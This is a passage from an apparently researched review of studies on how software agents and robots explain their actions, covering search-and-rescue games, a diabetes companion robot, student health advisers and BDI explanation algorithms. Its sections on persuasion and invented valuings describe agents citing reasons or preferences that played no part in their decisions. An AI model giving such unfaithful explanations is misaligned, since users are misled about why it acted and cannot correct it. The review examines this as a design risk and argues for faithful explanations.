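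The adaptive version adjusted to the time left and to what it had already explained, but not to the participant's trust or workload. It dropped a reason after giving it once, as Wang and colleagues' kitchen robot did.

RescueBot was a rule-based program, which Verhagen does not present as a BDI agent. It remembered the areas it had searched and the victims it had found, and the reasons it gave referred to this knowledge, its goals and its limitations. When it did not know where the next victim was, its rule was to go to the closest unsearched area, so an explanation that gave this reason matched the program.

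Each participant played twice. In the low-interdependence game, the person and the robot each had four victims and a separate place to bring them. In the high-interdependence game, they shared all eight victims. RescueBot also could not carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls, so it had to ask for help.

Participants trusted RescueBot more and felt they understood it better when it communicated than when it was silent. Adding reasons to its reports did not measurably increase either trust or perceived understanding. The team's score combined the time left, the number of victims rescued and whether they were rescued in the right order, and it did not differ significantly between the four versions. Workload did not differ either.

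Besides collecting self-reports of understanding, the researchers paused each game twice and asked eight questions about the robot, such as which areas it had searched and what it was doing. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Version of RescueBot | Low interdependence | High interdependence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |
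| Explainable | 47% | 71% |

With low interdependence, people knew far more about the robot if it communicated, whether or not it gave reasons. With high interdependence, they already knew a good deal about the silent robot, probably because they had to keep track of it to finish the task, and only the explainable version did significantly better than the silent one. The adaptive version scored only two points lower than the explainable one, which could easily be chance, so the result does not show that explaining all the time works better than explaining once.

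The explanations improved people's knowledge of the robot without detectably improving the team's score, perhaps because the effect on the score was too small. In Verhagen's analysis, when interdependence was high, each extra percentage point of correct answers went with 0.27 more points on the team's score, which runs from 0 to 100. People with the explainable robot answered about 15 percentage points more of the questions correctly than those with the silent one, which would correspond to about 4 points on the team's score. An experiment with 18 people per version could easily miss that difference. Even this gain is uncertain, because attentive players may simply both answer more questions correctly and rescue more victims.

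In the same analysis, trust in the robot did not predict the score. This counts against the idea that explanations help a team by increasing trust, although Verhagen suggests that trust may matter more in riskier tasks. A later experiment in the dissertation, with 80 participants, suggests that people can also learn how far to trust an agent by working with it. The agent made a deliberate mistake during the task. In teams where the human and the agent could carry out actions together, trust did not return to its earlier level, but it followed the agent's actual trustworthiness most closely.

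When participants found a victim first, they more often left the rescue to RescueBot if it gave reasons than if it was silent. Verhagen suggests that people are more inclined to let the robot finish when they hear that it is going to a room to pick up a certain victim. Harbers and colleagues had hoped for this coordination, but here it changed the division of work without improving the result.

Trust, reliance and the team's score were all lower with high interdependence. The game does not show whether depending on a robot has this effect in general, because the researchers also made the robot less capable in that condition. Participants had to carry every critically injured adult themselves because the robot couldn't, which gave them good reason to trust it less.

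### Adapting explanations to trust, workload and performance

People differ in how much explanation they need, so an agent might do better by adapting to its human teammate. Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork*, with 60 people playing another search-and-rescue game in which each team had eight minutes. When the agent, RescueBot, found a victim or an obstacle, it suggested what to do and could add several kinds of explanation, such as how confident it was or which features of the situation mattered most.

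Three versions estimated something about the participant during the game and changed the amount of explanation accordingly. A fourth, the baseline, varied the amount at random.

- The trust-aware version counted how many of its suggestions the person followed, and explained more when its estimate of their trust fell.
- The workload-aware version explained less when it estimated that the person's workload had risen.
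- The performance-aware version explained more when it predicted a lower score.

Participants trusted the trust-aware and workload-aware versions more than the baseline, although the workload-aware version did not significantly change their workload. Participants with the performance-aware version were more satisfied with the explanations than the baseline group (4.23 against 3.74 on a five-point scale), but their teams scored lower, averaging 19.2 points against 25.0.

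Verhagen and colleagues think that reading the agent's explanations slowed these teams down. The agent gave the most text to those doing worst, and reading it probably put them further behind. Their predicted score would then have dropped, and the agent would have given them still more text. An agent that stops explaining when time is short, as the adaptive version in the earlier experiment did, avoids this problem.

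These figures need some caution because the study compared three versions with the baseline on five measures. That makes 15 comparisons, and one in twenty such tests gives a significant result by chance alone. The researchers report four significant differences, the strongest with p = 0.0063, but none would remain significant under a standard correction for 15 tests, which requires p below about 0.0033. The fall in the score is plausible because there is an obvious way it could happen, but someone should repeat the experiment before designers rely on the result.

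It is also unclear whether the extra trust was a good thing. The trust-aware agent gave more reasons to people who rejected its suggestions, whether or not they were right to reject them, so it may simply have been more persuasive. Experiments with virtual health advisers have examined more directly how explanations affect whether people follow advice. RescueBot's explanations were based on how other people had decided, not on the agent's own beliefs and goals. The researchers had asked nine people what they would do in the game and which features had influenced them, and generated the suggestions and explanations from their answers.

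Kap's (2022) thesis, *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, tested explanations adapted to a person's role. In the study, 46 people led a search-and-rescue team with an agent that used either an explanation style suited to a team leader or randomly chosen styles. With the suited style, participants trusted and understood the agent more and were more satisfied with its explanations, but team performance and situation awareness did not improve significantly. Kap had chosen the styles by asking people in a separate questionnaire to rank them, so it is not surprising that participants liked them.

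### When explanations change what a team achieves

An agent can also show what it believes about its teammate. In an experiment in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025), a human worker walked to one of four stations, and an agent had to bring the right tool there without being told which station it was. Whenever the worker moved away from a station, the agent multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and rescaled all four to add up to 1. It committed to a station once that station's probability passed 0.95. If all four were equally likely at first, one step away from three of them would raise the fourth from 0.25 to about 0.87, and a second such step would raise it to about 0.99, which is enough for the agent to commit.

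The analysis covered 279 people in three groups. One group always saw which stations the agent still thought possible, another could see this by pressing a button, and the third never saw it. The groups needed practically the same number of steps (p = 0.965) and amount of time, and their satisfaction scores did not differ significantly, but their written comments differed. About half of those who always saw the agent's beliefs described it as waiting until it was confident, while 40 per cent of those who never saw them described its movements as random or inefficient. These percentages are rough because ChatGPT sorted the comments and one researcher then checked the results.

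The display seems to have helped people understand the agent, but that understanding was of little use in the game. A good player takes a direct route that makes the destination obvious, and participants in all three groups reported trying to do this. Amitai and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people trusted a robot or an AI agent more when it communicated its intentions, but did not perform better.

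Extra information can be a disadvantage. Verhagen describes a study by Li, Sun and Miller that used a version of Blocks World requiring some joint actions. People did better when the agent shared only its goals than when it also shared what it knew about the world. Similarly, *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) reports that explanations designed to take little mental effort to interpret, not just to be correct, improved task performance and reduced workload in tests with people.

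A simple calculation accounts for much of this evidence. Suppose an explanation takes c seconds to read, and there is a probability p that it leads the reader to a better choice, which saves g seconds. It makes the team faster on average only if

p × g > c

Suppose a wasted trip in the block game takes 30 seconds and the agent's stated goal prevents one such trip in every 50 messages. This saves 0.6 seconds per message, about the time it takes to read the extra clause, so the completion time would not change, as in Harbers and colleagues' experiment. The calculation is different for an operator who has to accept or reject a plan in every mission, because the reasons bear on a choice she is about to make, and a wrong choice may do far more harm than a short trip. For the struggling teams with the performance-aware robot, an explanation may have been no more likely to prevent a mistake than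 for other teams, but every extra line added reading time.

Explanations should therefore improve a team's results when someone has a decision to make, cannot work out the agent's reasons alone and has time to read the explanation. The firefighting robot that Verhagen developed with the Rotterdam fire brigade seems to meet these conditions. It chooses where to go next in a burning building and explains the choice while it drives there. Poor visibility makes it hard to steer a robot by camera, so the person outside may have no other way to know why it turned left. However, the evaluation compared this robot with one that people steered remotely, so the two differed in how they moved as well as in whether they gave reasons. A comparison with the same robot driving itself without explanations would show what the explanations contribute.

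## A robot companion for children with diabetes and virtual health advisers

RescueBot explained a task that it and the person were doing together. A health adviser explains advice that only the user can carry out, so an obvious way to judge its explanations is by whether people follow the advice, but the most persuasive reason may not be the one the program acted on.

*Explaining Robot Behaviour* (Kaptein, 2020) describes studies of this kind that Kaptein carried out with Joost Broekens, Koen Hindriks and Mark Neerincx. The studies were part of PAL (Personal Assistant for a healthy Lifestyle), a European project that helped children manage type 1 diabetes. The children met a small humanoid robot, a Nao, at the hospital and used a virtual version of it on a tablet at home. Each child agreed on learning goals with a health professional, such as recognising a hypo (when blood sugar falls too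 low). PAL then offered quizzes, videos and tips that supported those goals.

### Goals or beliefs, for children and for parents

The robot was a BDI agent with a goal tree much like the pancake cook's. When a child was in a good mood, it tried to teach the child about diabetes; otherwise, it tried to cheer the child up. Like the cook, it could explain an action by citing its parent goal or its enabling belief. In one example, the robot had told a fictional boy called Jimmy to take dextrose, a sugar, during a hypo. The goal explanation was that the robot wanted to teach Jimmy to cope with hypos. The belief explanation was that Jimmy didn't yet know how to correct his blood sugar.

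At a Dutch camp for children with diabetes, a Nao robot presented nine such actions to 19 children aged 8 to 11 and 19 parents aged 35 to 48. It read out both explanations of each action, and participants chose the one that better helped them understand why the robot had acted. The median child chose the goal for six of the nine actions and the median parent for seven. Both groups chose goals significantly more than half the time, and the difference between the groups was just significant (p = 0.042).

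Kaptein had predicted this difference. He suggests that adults want to know what a lesson is for, while children may be more interested in seeing things from a robot's point of view, which a belief explanation requires. The experiment tested neither idea. A gap of one choice in nine is weak support for giving children and adults different explanations, and using goals for both would have pleased most people in each group.

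The overall preference for goals matches the pancake study but not the dishwasher survey. Participants knew that the robot sometimes taught Jimmy and sometimes played with him, but not which lesson a particular action was meant to teach, so they could learn something new from the goal. They also knew a lot about diabetes, which fits Harbers and colleagues' suggestion that people familiar with a subject prefer goals. To test that suggestion, the researchers would have needed a third group of people who knew little about the disease.

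### Emotions as a third kind of reason

People also explain their actions by how they felt. Someone might say that she phoned the hospital because she was scared of having a hypo. To find out whether people explain robots' actions in this way, Kaptein and his colleagues showed online participants a video of a character called Robin in a distressing conversation. An actor, an actress or a humanoid robot played Robin, who responded in one of seven ways, such as confronting the other person or apologising. The researchers then asked why Robin had responded like that and analysed 547 answers.

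A text-analysis program found no emotion words in 28 per cent of the explanations of the robot and 21 per cent of the explanations of the human actors. On average, emotion words made up about 7 per cent of the words in explanations of the robot and about 9 per cent in those of the humans. Kaptein concludes that a robot often needs emotions to explain itself as a person would.

The word count supports a weaker claim, because it includes emotions that belong to someone other than Robin. One participant wrote that Robin was trying to calm the man and keep him as a customer. The program counted "calm" as an emotion word, but the sentence explains Robin's behaviour by a goal. Another wrote that Robin's programming made it respond this way to customers' frustrations, which does not explain the behaviour by Robin's own feelings. To find out how often participants gave Robin's emotions as the reason,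 someone would have to read the answers and count them. The researchers also chose distressing scenes on purpose, to find out whether people use emotions at all when they explain a robot's behaviour. People may use them much less to explain ordinary actions, such as asking a quiz question.

An agent with emotions could give them as reasons. Kaptein also designed a framework that derives emotions from a BDI agent's beliefs and desires. For example, an agent might have the goal that a child can recognise a hypo. If the agent comes to believe that the child can, the framework might derive happiness. The program would then store the happiness in the same way as a goal, and an experimenter could check an explanation against it.

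PAL's emotional explanations didn't use this framework. They reworded the same goal, so that "I want you to learn" became "It would make me happy if you learn", without PAL simulating any happiness. Kaptein gives two reasons. The researchers needed to control the exact wording to compare the conditions cleanly, and nobody yet knew which of its simulated emotions an agent should mention, or when.

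### Three months with explanations and without

The longest study followed 48 children aged 6 to 14 (25 Dutch and 23 Italian) for two and a half to three months. Each child alternated between explanations worded as goals, the same explanations worded as emotions, and no explanations. The condition changed every week in the first phase and at every login in the second.

PAL could explain why it asked a quiz question, gave a tip or suggested a task. The suggestions came whenever a child logged in during the second phase. The screen showed four tasks, and the virtual robot recommended the one at the top. The researchers expected children to follow these suggestions more often if they knew the purpose, but the opposite happened:

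| Condition | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 23% |
| Explanation worded as a goal | 7% |
| Explanation worded as an emotion | 11% |

Explanations made no detectable difference to how long the children kept playing a quiz or how often they asked for another tip. Children could also ask for an explanation by pressing a question mark, but only three requested explanations in both styles.

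The result about suggestions comes from only 15 children. The conditions differed significantly overall (p = 0.037), but neither style of explanation differed significantly from no explanation after correction for multiple comparisons. When Kaptein pooled the results for the two styles, children followed 9 per cent of the explained suggestions and 23 per cent of those without an explanation (p = 0.011). This comparison wasn't among his original hypotheses, so the effect needs confirming in a larger group.

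The 23 per cent is also slightly below the 25 per cent expected if children had ignored the robot and picked one of the four tasks at random. Children could also close the screen without choosing anything, which counted as not following the suggestion, so the figures don't isolate the influence of the recommendation. They do suggest that an explanation made children avoid the top task or leave the screen.

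The first of the three causes Kaptein proposes is that children didn't read the longer messages and so chose more or less at random. Random choice would bring the rate to about 25 per cent, not 9, unless the long text also made children close the screen. A second possibility is stubbornness, since a child who hears that a task is good for her may decide she doesn't feel like practising.

Other researchers have picked up the third cause. Winikoff, who found that full explanations could lower people's confidence in an agent, summarises it as giving participants information they already knew. The original idea is slightly different. A child hears that a quiz will teach her to recognise a hypo, thinks she can already do that, and picks another task. She may not have known the purpose of the quiz, even though she already knew its content.

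How PAL chose what to say makes this cause more plausible. A single video could serve many unrelated learning goals, and listing them all would have made the explanation too long, so the program named one at random. It could therefore name the one goal that a child had already mastered and leave out several that she hadn't. However, PAL was meant to work towards goals that the child had set with a health professional, and she presumably hadn't mastered those at the start.

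The researchers couldn't ask the children why they had chosen a task, so this cause remains a guess. Researchers could test it fairly easily by having PAL ask a child about a topic just before suggesting a task on it, and explain the suggestion half of the time. If the cause is right, the explanations should mainly discourage children who answered correctly from choosing the task. The lower figure would then be good news, because the explanations would have helped children skip lessons they didn't need.

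### Advisers that cite the user's own beliefs and goals

PAL explained its suggestions by citing the robot's own goals. Abdulrahman, Richards and colleagues (2019) point out in *Belief-based agent explanations to encourage behaviour change* that explainable agents usually take this approach and seldom refer to the user's beliefs, plans or goals. They created Sarah, a virtual adviser who does refer to them when giving university students tips for reducing study stress.

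Sarah first asks what the student thinks about an activity, and the student picks an answer from a list, for example that studying in a group is a waste of time. The program stores this in a user model, separate from the agent's own beliefs, and chooses a version of the advice whose conditions match the model. If the student asks why, Sarah gives an explanation the researchers wrote in advance. It cites the student's belief ("you think") or goal ("you want to"), repeats the advice, and adds information about how to follow it and how it could help.

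In *Modelling Working Alliance Using User-aware Explainable Embodied Conversational Agent for Behaviour Change*, Abdulrahman and Richards (2019) tested explanations based on the user's beliefs with 68 undergraduates. They looked at students' intention to change their behaviour, their trust in the agent, and the working alliance, a term from psychotherapy for the bond between therapist and patient and their agreement on goals and tasks. How well the explanations worked depended on the students' gender, stress and academic ambitions.

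*Reason Explanation for Encouraging Behaviour Change Intention* (Abdulrahman, Richards and Bilgin, 2021) compared explanations that cited the student's beliefs, goals, or both. In an experiment with 91 first-year students in Australia, 33 heard explanations citing their beliefs, 34 their goals and 24 both. Sarah advised all of them to join a study group, exercise regularly and meet new people. Before and after the conversation, the students rated how often they intended to do each of these.

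Students who heard about only their beliefs or only their goals reported significantly stronger intentions to exercise, meet people and join a study group. Those who heard about both reported significantly stronger intentions to exercise and meet people, but not to join a study group. The changes didn't differ significantly between the three groups as a whole. Among students under 21, however, the combined explanation raised the intention to join a study group less than the other two did. The researchers suspect this was because the combined conversation was about a third longer than the others.

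Trust and working alliance didn't differ significantly between the groups either. The working alliance questionnaire may not suit a virtual character well, because students marked between 17 and 24 per cent of the questions about their bond with Sarah as not applicable. Students who trusted her more were more likely to strengthen their intentions to exercise and to meet people, whichever type of explanation they had heard. This fits Abdulrahman and colleagues' conclusion that intention also depends on the user's situation, the relationship with the agent, the recommended behaviour and how willing the person already was.

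Every student received explanations, so the experiment can't show that the explanations caused the rise in intentions. The advice alone, or a few minutes of thinking about study stress, might have caused it. Only 46 students answered a second survey three weeks later. Their average intentions were still above the starting level in seven of the nine combinations of group and activity, but they hadn't carried out the advice as recommended. The researchers attributed this to the uncertainty of the COVID-19 rules.

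The results also don't show whether citing the user's reasons works better than citing the agent's, which the researchers list as a topic for a later trial. Comparing Sarah with PAL can't answer this, because Sarah's students said what they intended to do, while PAL's children chose a task on a screen. A student who has just received advice can report a good intention without having to act on it.

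### Explaining advice and persuading someone to follow it

A student who asks Sarah "why?" may want to know why the program recommended a study group, or why she should join one. An answer to the first question should be faithful to the program, but an answer to the second should give her good reasons for joining, even if they played no part in the program's recommendation.

Sarah's explanations mostly answer the second question. She gave every student the same three pieces of advice, in much the same order. If a student had said that group study was useful instead of a waste of time, the program would still have recommended a study group. A test like Debrief's would therefore show that the student's belief affected the wording of the advice but not the choice of it. With the same design, an adviser could instead choose its advice based on the user's beliefs, recommending a sports team to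 someone who finds that company helps her exercise and a daily walk to someone else. "Because you think exercising in a group helps" would then be a faithful explanation.

In a later paper, *Changing users' health behaviour intentions through an embodied conversational agent*, Abdulrahman, Richards and Bilgin (2023) write that encouraging someone to change their behaviour means persuading them to change their goals, or their beliefs about the behaviour or their ability to perform it. A patient may well want an adviser that does this, and a doctor who mentions a patient's grandchildren when urging him to stop smoking isn't deceiving him. Persuasion becomes deceptive when the program presents a reason as its own because that reason is effective.

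A designer can program the agent to look at the factors that determined its advice and cite the one most likely to persuade the user to follow it. The agent will then name only real factors, though it may leave out one that the user would have wanted to know. If the designer also lets the agent cite reasons that played no part in the advice, its explanation will be faithful only by coincidence.

The goals PAL cited came from the list of goals the activity served, so they were true, though not necessarily complete. Its remark about being happy was outside R. The remark probably made the robot sound friendlier, but children didn't follow the emotional suggestions significantly more often than the ones worded as goals (p = 0.62). They may still have believed that the robot cared how they did, and younger children in particular may not have realised that the sentence was only a choice of wording.

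Judging explanations by their effect can also lead a designer to remove honest ones. If the aim were for children to accept PAL's suggestions, the results would favour giving no reasons, even if the reasons had helped some children choose a more useful task. To tell whether that happened, researchers would have to compare what children learned about diabetes with and without explanations. They couldn't do this in the PAL study because every child switched between conditions.

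## The coffee example: adding preferences to beliefs and goals

PAL told children what a suggested task was for, but not why it had picked that task from the four on the screen. An agent with several usable options, such as the laundry robot when the dryer is free, needs a valuing to explain its choice. A valuing is a preference for one option over the others.

### Three ways to get coffee

Winikoff and colleagues introduce valuings through Jo, an academic who is visiting another university and needs coffee. The kitchen near his colleague Ann's office has a free machine, which requires a staff card and produces something that barely counts as coffee. Ann has a machine in her office that makes good coffee from pods, also for free. A shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee at a high price. The goal tree looks like this:

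- Goal: get coffee (do one of the three below)
  - Plan: get kitchen coffee (condition: a staff card is available; bad, free; do all three in order)
    - Goal: get a staff card (do one of the two below)
      - Action: get own card (condition: the agent has one)
      - Action: get a colleague's card (condition: a colleague is available)
    - Action: go to the kitchen
    - Action: get coffee
  - Plan: get office coffee (condition: Ann is in her office; good, free; do all three in order)
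    - Action: go to the office
    - Action: get a pod
    - Action: get coffee
  - Plan: get shop coffee (condition: the agent has money; very good, expensive; do all three in order)
    - Action: go to the shop
    - Action: pay
    - Action: get coffee

Each of the three plans has a label with its quality, cost and distance. For Ann's office the label is (good, none, dist(L, office)), where L is Jo's current location. Jo cares most about quality, then cost, then distance.

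If Ann is out and Jo has no money, the kitchen is his only option, and those two beliefs explain why he went there. Now suppose Ann is in, Jo has money, and he goes to the shop. "I wanted coffee and I had money" is true, but it would have been just as true if he had gone to Ann's office. He chose the shop because he preferred very good coffee to good coffee, despite the price. The single-item explanations in the firefighting and pancake studies could not include such a preference.

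### The algorithm, rule by rule

The algorithm takes the goal tree, the trace of actions and a question of the form "why did you do X?", and returns a set of explanatory factors. Each factor is a desire (D), a belief (B) or a valuing (V). If X is not in the trace, the answer is simply that the agent didn't do it. Otherwise, in the version that Winikoff defines formally, the algorithm applies five rules:

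1. *Goals above the action.* It includes every goal on the path from X to the top of the tree, except those that offer a choice. "I wanted office coffee" already implies "I wanted coffee", so the more general goal adds nothing.
2. *Preconditions.* It includes whatever had to hold for X and for the actions before it. It leaves out anything that an earlier step in a fixed sequence brought about. Getting coffee at the shop requires being there, for example, but going to the shop took care of that.
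3. *Conditions on the path.* It includes the condition of X itself and of every node above it, such as having money for the shop.
4. *Options ruled out.* At every *one* node above X, it includes the failed conditions of the options the agent could not take.
5. *Preferences.* At the same nodes, for every option that the agent could have taken but didn't, it includes a valuing.

Rules 4 and 5 divide the rejected options between them. Let Nₓ be the option the agent took at a *one* node, and Nᵢ one of the others:

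- If the condition of Nᵢ was false, the factor is B: ¬cond(Nᵢ).
- If the condition of Nᵢ was true, the factor is V: Nᵢ < Nₓ, meaning that the agent preferred Nₓ.

The other two types of choice need less explanation. At a *sone* node, where the agent considers its options in a fixed order, rule 4 covers only the options before the chosen one, and rule 5 does not apply. At an *xone* node, neither rule applies because the options exclude each other, so the chosen option's condition already implies that the others were unavailable.

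In Winikoff's example, an agent gets its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A colleague's card was also available, the agent had money, and Ann was not in her office. A user asks why the agent got its own card. That action's ancestors in the tree are getting a staff card (*one*), getting kitchen coffee (*seq*) and getting coffee (*one*).

| Rule | What the algorithm finds | Factors |
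|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only one of the three goals above the action, kitchen coffee, is not a choice | D: get kitchen coffee |
| 2 | The action requires the agent to have its own card, and no action came before it | B: has own card |
| 3 | The action's condition is again having the card, and the kitchen plan's condition is that a card is available | B: staff card available |
| 4 | Ann's absence ruled out her office | B: Ann not in office |
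| 5 | The agent could have used a colleague's card or gone to the shop | V: colleague's card < own card; V: shop coffee < kitchen coffee |

Rules 2 and 3 both produce the factor that the agent has its own card, but the set includes it only once, so there are six factors in total. Six is a lot for a question about a card, and four of them concern the choice of coffee. Winikoff therefore also lets the user name the alternative she expected, which removes most of them.

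### Giving a reason for the preference

A user who is told "I preferred shop coffee to kitchen coffee" may ask why. Winikoff and colleagues answer this with a second algorithm, which compares the labels on the plans and writes the result in English. If quality matters most to Jo, he explains paying at the shop by saying that he had money, that the shop has the best coffee and quality is the most important attribute, that he had to pay to get the coffee, and that he wanted shop coffee. If other attributes can outweigh quality, he might explain that he chose the kitchen despite its poorer coffee because it was cheaper and closer.

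The remark about having to pay is a *link*, another kind of factor in this version. The algorithm adds a link when an action achieves something that a later action requires. It also records failures. Suppose Jo sets out for Ann's office, but she has left for a meeting by the time he arrives, so he goes to the shop instead. His explanation is that he had money, prefers good coffee to bad, and had tried and failed to get pod coffee. Unlike those from the virtual firefighter algorithm, these explanations can include a change of plan, provided that the first plan failed. A firefighter who leaves a fire to rescue someone has not failed at anything, so his change of goal would still be missing from the explanation.

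One of the published example sentences omits price, which the listener would probably want to know about. Jo starts near the shop and cares equally about quality and price, and less about distance. The sentence gives the shop's "better quality and distance" as the reason for preferring it to both alternatives, but the shop is the worst of the three on price. The sentence about the kitchen uses "despite" to introduce the drawback, and a programmer could use the same form here.

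### What people preferred

Winikoff and colleagues first tested such explanations in a survey of 109 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant read about Jo, learned which coffee he had chosen, and ranked five explanations. For the coffee from Ann's office, these were:

- a valuing and a belief: "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money"
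- a vague valuing: "This is the best possible coffee available"
- a specific valuing: that it was better than the kitchen's coffee and cheaper than the shop's
- beliefs only: that he had no money and Ann was in her room
- the goal and the belief that made the action possible, as Harbers recommends: that he wanted coffee and Ann was in her room

The first and third explanations did best, though within individual groups of participants the difference was often too small to be significant. The vague valuing did worst, except in the group that saw Jo go to the shop, where the coffee really was the best. Stating a preference is therefore not enough to please people. From "the best possible", a listener can't tell what Jo compared or on what grounds.

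In the second survey, reported in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) asked participants to imagine, instead of Jo, a phone assistant called SAM that can act without being told to. The user normally gets home on foot, by bicycle if one is available, or by bus if she has money for the fare. One afternoon, as she is about to leave, SAM tells her it has bought her a bus ticket. She usually walks or cycles, so she is surprised and presses a "please explain" button.

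The full explanation has four parts. No bicycle was available, but money was (beliefs). The bus is faster than walking, and SAM believes that speed matters most to the user (valuing). The user needed a ticket to take the bus (link). SAM wanted to let her catch the bus (goal). The other four explanations use only some of these parts.

The 74 participants came mainly from university lectures, emails to students and social media. They rated how believable, acceptable and comprehensible each explanation was, then ranked all five. The rankings fell into three tiers:

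| Explanation contains | Tier |
|---|---|
| Valuing and beliefs | 1 |
| Valuing, beliefs, goal and link | 2 |
| Valuing only | 2 |
| Beliefs and goal | 3 |
| Beliefs only | 3 |

Winikoff and Sidorenko then estimated the effect of each part of an explanation, using a statistical model that treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the favourite out of five, then the favourite of the remaining four, and so on. Including a valuing multiplied the odds that someone would prefer an explanation by about 11. Beliefs multiplied them by 2.3 and a goal by 1.7, which was not a significant difference. A link cut the odds by about two-thirds, but only the longest explanation contained one, so participants may have disliked its length rather than the link.

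The factor of 11 is probably too high. The explanation with a valuing and beliefs differs from the one with only beliefs just by adding the valuing. In the study's separate estimates for whole explanations, the odds of preferring the one with the valuing were about 4.7 times the odds of preferring the other. That is still a much larger effect than any other part of an explanation had.

The scenario also favours valuings. With no bicycle but enough money, SAM could choose between the bus and walking, so the beliefs alone could not explain the ticket. The user is surprised to be neither cycling nor walking, and the missing bicycle explains only why she isn't cycling. If she also had a sprained ankle, the bus would be the only option, and people might be quite satisfied with the beliefs. This would fit the novices' preference for beliefs in the firefighting study, since having no water leaves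 foam as the only option. These surveys suggest that people want a valuing when the agent had a real choice.

Winikoff and Sidorenko also conclude that single-factor explanations, which Harbers, Broekens and Kaptein had used, are too short. The best explanation was longer than the two that contained only a valuing or only beliefs. But the valuing alone tied with the full four-part explanation and beat the combination of beliefs and goal, so the kind of factor seems to have mattered more than the number. The results support the advice not to limit explanations to one belief or one goal, but they do not show that longer explanations are better in general.

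Participants found it easier to imagine a human giving only the valuing than the full explanation, but they rated the full explanation as a more acceptable account of the software's behaviour. People may therefore expect different things from a natural answer and a complete one. A designer who wants both could begin with the valuing and offer the rest on request.

### Trust in SAM and trust in technology

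The survey also asked participants how strongly they agreed that they trusted SAM because it could give them a relevant explanation. Their answers correlated moderately (ρ = 0.46) with their general attitude to technology, including AI. Squaring the correlation suggests that the two measures share about a fifth of their variation. Winikoff and Sidorenko find this encouraging, because explanations could hardly have changed participants' trust in SAM if their general attitude had determined it almost completely.

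The correlation leaves room for explanations to affect trust in SAM, but it doesn't show that they do. Every participant saw explanations, and the question assumed that any trust in SAM came from them. Winikoff and Sidorenko also argue that general attitudes to technology could have influenced trust in SAM but not the reverse, because participants answered the general questions before they encountered SAM. But their description of the survey puts those questions at the end. If that order is correct, participants' impressions of SAM could have affected their answers about technology.

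### Whether the agent really had the preference

SAM existed only as a description, so its explanations did not reflect how any actual program worked. Participants would have rated an invented valuing the same as one that SAM had acted on. Because people like valuings so much, designers have a reason to include them whether or not they are accurate.

Rule 5 can easily report a preference the agent doesn't have. If another option was available and the agent didn't take it, the algorithm infers that the agent preferred what it did take, without looking up a stored preference. In the staff card example, Jo had money and cared most about quality, so his priorities would have sent him to the shop. The agent in the example went to the kitchen, so the algorithm reports that it preferred kitchen coffee. None of the five rules checks this against the agent's priorities.

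Many BDI programs do not compare options. *No Pizza for You*, by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, notes that programmers often have to choose between plans themselves, and may do so by the order of the plans in a file. Suppose the coffee agent works like this, with the kitchen first in the file and its own card listed before a colleague's. It would behave as in the example. The designer should then draw both choices as *sone* nodes, and the explanation has only three factors: the agent wanted kitchen coffee, a staff card was available, and it had its own. If the designer draws them as *one* nodes instead, the algorithm adds three more factors. Two are preferences that the program never formed. The third, Ann's absence, is true but irrelevant, because the agent would have gone to the kitchen even if she had been in.

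The order of the file can arguably be called a preference, since the agent would always choose the kitchen over the shop if both were possible. This supports the statement "I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee", but not the reason usually given with it, that the kitchen was cheaper and closer. An experimenter could test that reason by rerunning the decision, as Debrief did, with one label changed. If the agent still goes to the kitchen when the shop's coffee is free, cost played no part in the choice. In a program that follows the file order, changing any of the labels would make no difference.

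Cranefield and colleagues built a program in which such a test should come out differently. Their example is a robot that orders meals for an elderly person and must choose between pizza, a frozen meal and toast. The designer labels plans with their effects on values such as health, wealth, sustainability and the user's desires. Each value v has a target T(v) and a current level of satisfaction S(v), which falls over time if nothing promotes the value. Its importance for a goal g is

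CI(v) = sal(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v))

Here sal(v, g) is how much the value matters for that goal, and f is a function the designer chooses, which can give large shortfalls much more weight than small ones. Before the robot pursues the goal, a separate program called a constraint solver searches for the best combination of plans, using a weighted sum over the values. The robot's plans contain an extra condition that lets it adopt only those the solver picked.

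Pizza raises desire by 20 and lowers health by 5, while the frozen meal raises both by 10. Let d and h be the current importance of desire and health. If we ignore the other values, pizza scores 20d − 5h and the frozen meal 10d + 10h, so the frozen meal has the higher score when h is more than two-thirds of d. After a week of poor meals, health is far below its target, so h is large and the robot orders the frozen meal. "I preferred the frozen meal because your health needed it more" is a faithful explanation, because the robot would have ordered pizza if health had been close enough to its target.

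The same robot may order pizza a week later and truthfully report the opposite preference, so its explanation has to use the levels from the time of the decision. The original coffee algorithm does not record when things happened, and Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues acknowledge in *AgentSpeaX* that this limits it when an agent carries out the same plan repeatedly. They attach a time to every factor, including valuings, so that an explanation reflects what the agent did when it ran and not what its plans suggest it should have done. The log would also have to record whether stored values or the order of a file decided the choice, because a time stamp alone does not show that.

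A valuing can also be faithful but mistaken. The figures of 20 and −5 for pizza are a designer's estimates. SAM's explanation included the belief that speed was the most important factor for the user, but she usually walks or cycles, which suggests she has other priorities. If a real assistant had stored that belief and bought the ticket because of it, the explanation would be faithful, and the user would know what to correct. An invented valuing would be worse than no explanation here, because she might correct a setting that doesn't affect what the assistant buys.

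Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* avoids the risk by leaving preferences out. It explains why an agent did not take an alternative by finding the logged event that made it impossible, such as a robot noticing that there was no beer in the fridge. The method assumes that at least one condition of the alternative failed. That holds for Ann's office, but not for the shop, since the agent had money and could have gone there. For the shop, the method has no event to report. Giving no explanation is less informative than reporting a real preference, but better than reporting a false one.

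A designer who wants to cover every case could have the program log how it made each choice and word the explanation to match. An agent that compared stored values could give its preference and the attribute that decided it. An agent that follows a list could say that it had a staff card and that the kitchen is first on its list. Neither survey included an explanation of this list-based kind, so it is not known how people would rate it against the valuings they liked.

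## Answering "why this instead of that?"

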